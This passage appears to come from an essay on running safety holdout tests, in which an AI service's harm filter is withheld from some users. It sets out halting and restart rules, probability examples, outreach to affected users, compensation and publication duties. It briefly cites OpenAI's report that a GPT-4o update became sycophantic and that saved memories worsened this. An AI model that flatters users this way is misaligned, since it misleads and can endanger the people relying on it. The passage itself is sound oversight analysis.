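4. The test restarts only if the monitoring board and the ethics committee both agree in writing. The sponsor can give them evidence and can decide not to restart, but it can't overrule them.
5. Until they agree, everyone keeps the safeguard. A halt never means ending the comparison by removing the safeguard from the protected group too.

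If anyone on the list can halt the test alone, the most nervous person may halt it needlessly. Suppose the list has six people, and each has a 2% chance of halting the test needlessly in any week. Over four weeks, the chance of at least one needless halt is 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%. But if each person has a 30% chance of noticing a real problem that the software misses, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. The 88% is optimistic, because colleagues tend to overlook the same things, but a much better chance of catching the problem is still worth a few lost days.

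A company controls its own software, so it could ignore these rules. The sponsor can make that harder by requiring a code from the board's chair before anyone can switch the safeguard off again. The contract should let the board inform the ethics committee and the public if the company overrides a halt. The ethics committee should treat any new test of the same safeguard as a restart of the halted one. Otherwise the sponsor could end the halted test and begin an identical one with the count at zero.

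### A disputed signal on a Saturday

Suppose that in the second week of the four-week test, with 100,000 people in the holdout group, four serious events have been counted, and the boundary for that week is six. On Saturday evening a mother writes that her son is in hospital after following the model's advice on a drug dose. The experiment owner tells the engineer on call to wait until Monday, because nobody has confirmed the story.

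The engineer should restore the filter immediately. If the filter wrongly blocks 4,000 harmless requests a month per 100,000 users, as in an earlier example, restoring it for two days will block about 270. If it prevents two out of three serious events, two days without it will injure about 0.6 extra people on average. Even if the engineer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the filter works that well, halting the test would block about 4,700 harmless requests for each injury it prevents. Most of those blocks would delay someone by a minute or two, so halting is clearly worthwhile.

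On Monday the board learns that the son was in the protected group, so the missing filter can't have caused his injury. His case still counts as an event in that group and suggests that the filter has a gap. The board and the ethics committee let the test continue. The sponsor can add two days at the end, and its analysts leave the paused days out of the holdout group's exposure.

### An executive who wants more data

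Suppose instead that the count reaches six at the end of week two and the software halts the test. An executive wants to finish the four weeks. She thinks two of the six injuries had nothing to do with the service, and she argues that if the test stops now, people will have taken the risk for nothing.

Six events in two weeks are about 13 times (3^6 × e^(−4)) as likely if the filter prevents two out of three serious events as if it is redundant. If those are the only possibilities and seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the filter prevents serious events is now about 93%. Running the test for two more weeks without another stop would injure about 3.7 extra people on average.

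The extra data also couldn't give her the result she wants, because with six events the test has already failed to meet its non-inferiority margin.

The separate committee that judges events can still address the executive's point about the two injuries by reviewing all six cases. If it rejects two, four remain, and a count of four is only about 1.5 times as likely if the filter works as it is if the filter doesn't. The board and the ethics committee could then reasonably allow a restart, with the four events still counted. The executive shouldn't choose which cases the committee reviews, because she would have no reason to look for injuries that the committee had wrongly left out.

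### Restoring protection and finding the people affected

When a test stops, the company should check that every account in the holdout group has the safeguard again. Old conversations may still pose some danger, because users can reread a harmful reply and the model uses earlier messages when it writes new ones. Memory features could have a similar effect. OpenAI found that users' saved memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases.

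The company can run the filter over the holdout group's stored conversations to find the replies it would have blocked. In the earlier example of the 1% holdout, the filter should find about 200 of the 300 people who received a dangerous reply. It would have missed the others' replies anyway. The company should hide or correct the dangerous replies and have trained people contact those who received them. If a conversation suggests that a user is in immediate danger, somebody should try to help that day.

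The company should also check everyone else for injuries, since a conversation that looks harmless can still have hurt somebody. It should keep checking for some time after the safeguard is back, as the monitoring board would. If the logs identify a bystander, such as the target of a fraud, the company should warn that person too. It also owes a debriefing to users who did not know about the test.

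### Compensating people who were injured

The Declaration of Helsinki calls for appropriate compensation and treatment for people harmed by taking part in research. US federal rules don't require either. When a study poses more than minimal risk, researchers only have to tell participants whether compensation or treatment is available. The rules also bar researchers from making participants give up their legal rights as a condition of taking part.

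Often no one can know which injuries a test caused, so a court that asks only whether the test more likely than not caused each injury may decide every claim the same way. In the worst case of the four-week test, all 12 injured people might win, although 4 of them would have been injured without the test. If the filter prevents only one in three events, 6 people are injured, 2 of them because of the test, and all 6 might lose.

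A sponsor can avoid this unfairness by paying each person in proportion to the chance that the missing filter caused their injury. In the second case, each of the 6 would receive a third of full compensation, and the total would match the harm caused by the missing filter. But the sponsor should pay for medical care in full, because an injured person needs the whole treatment. It shouldn't make injured people prove fault or give up the right to sue. Bystanders should be eligible on the same terms, especially since they never had a chance to refuse.

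The sponsor must have the money for compensation before the test starts. Bad luck could push the number of injuries above the 12 expected in the worst case, so the sponsor should be able to compensate at least 18 people. A sponsor that can't afford this should run a smaller test or none.

### Reporting the result

A company should publish the result even if it stopped the test early for commercial reasons. Otherwise it could abandon any test that was going badly and publish only reassuring results. The report should include the original plan, the number of people exposed, every serious event in each group, and who halted the test and when. If the company rejected any of the board's advice, the report should also include that advice and the reasons for rejecting it.

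OpenAI published its detailed account of the GPT-4o update only four days after the rollback began, and it disclosed its testers' doubts, which it could have left out. But readers had only the company's word for what happened. The monitoring board for a holdout should therefore be free to publish its own account. METR has promised to be open about the limits of its access to Anthropic, and a board should be just as open about the limits of its own access.

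A test that stops at a boundary also tends to overestimate the harm, because an unlucky run of events makes stopping more likely. If the test stops at the end of week one with 4 events, the estimated rate is 4 per 100,000 user-weeks, above the experts' worst case of 3. The company should publish the range of rates consistent with the data as well as the single estimate.

The sponsor should report a serious result within days to other companies with similar filters, because they may be running the same test on their own users.
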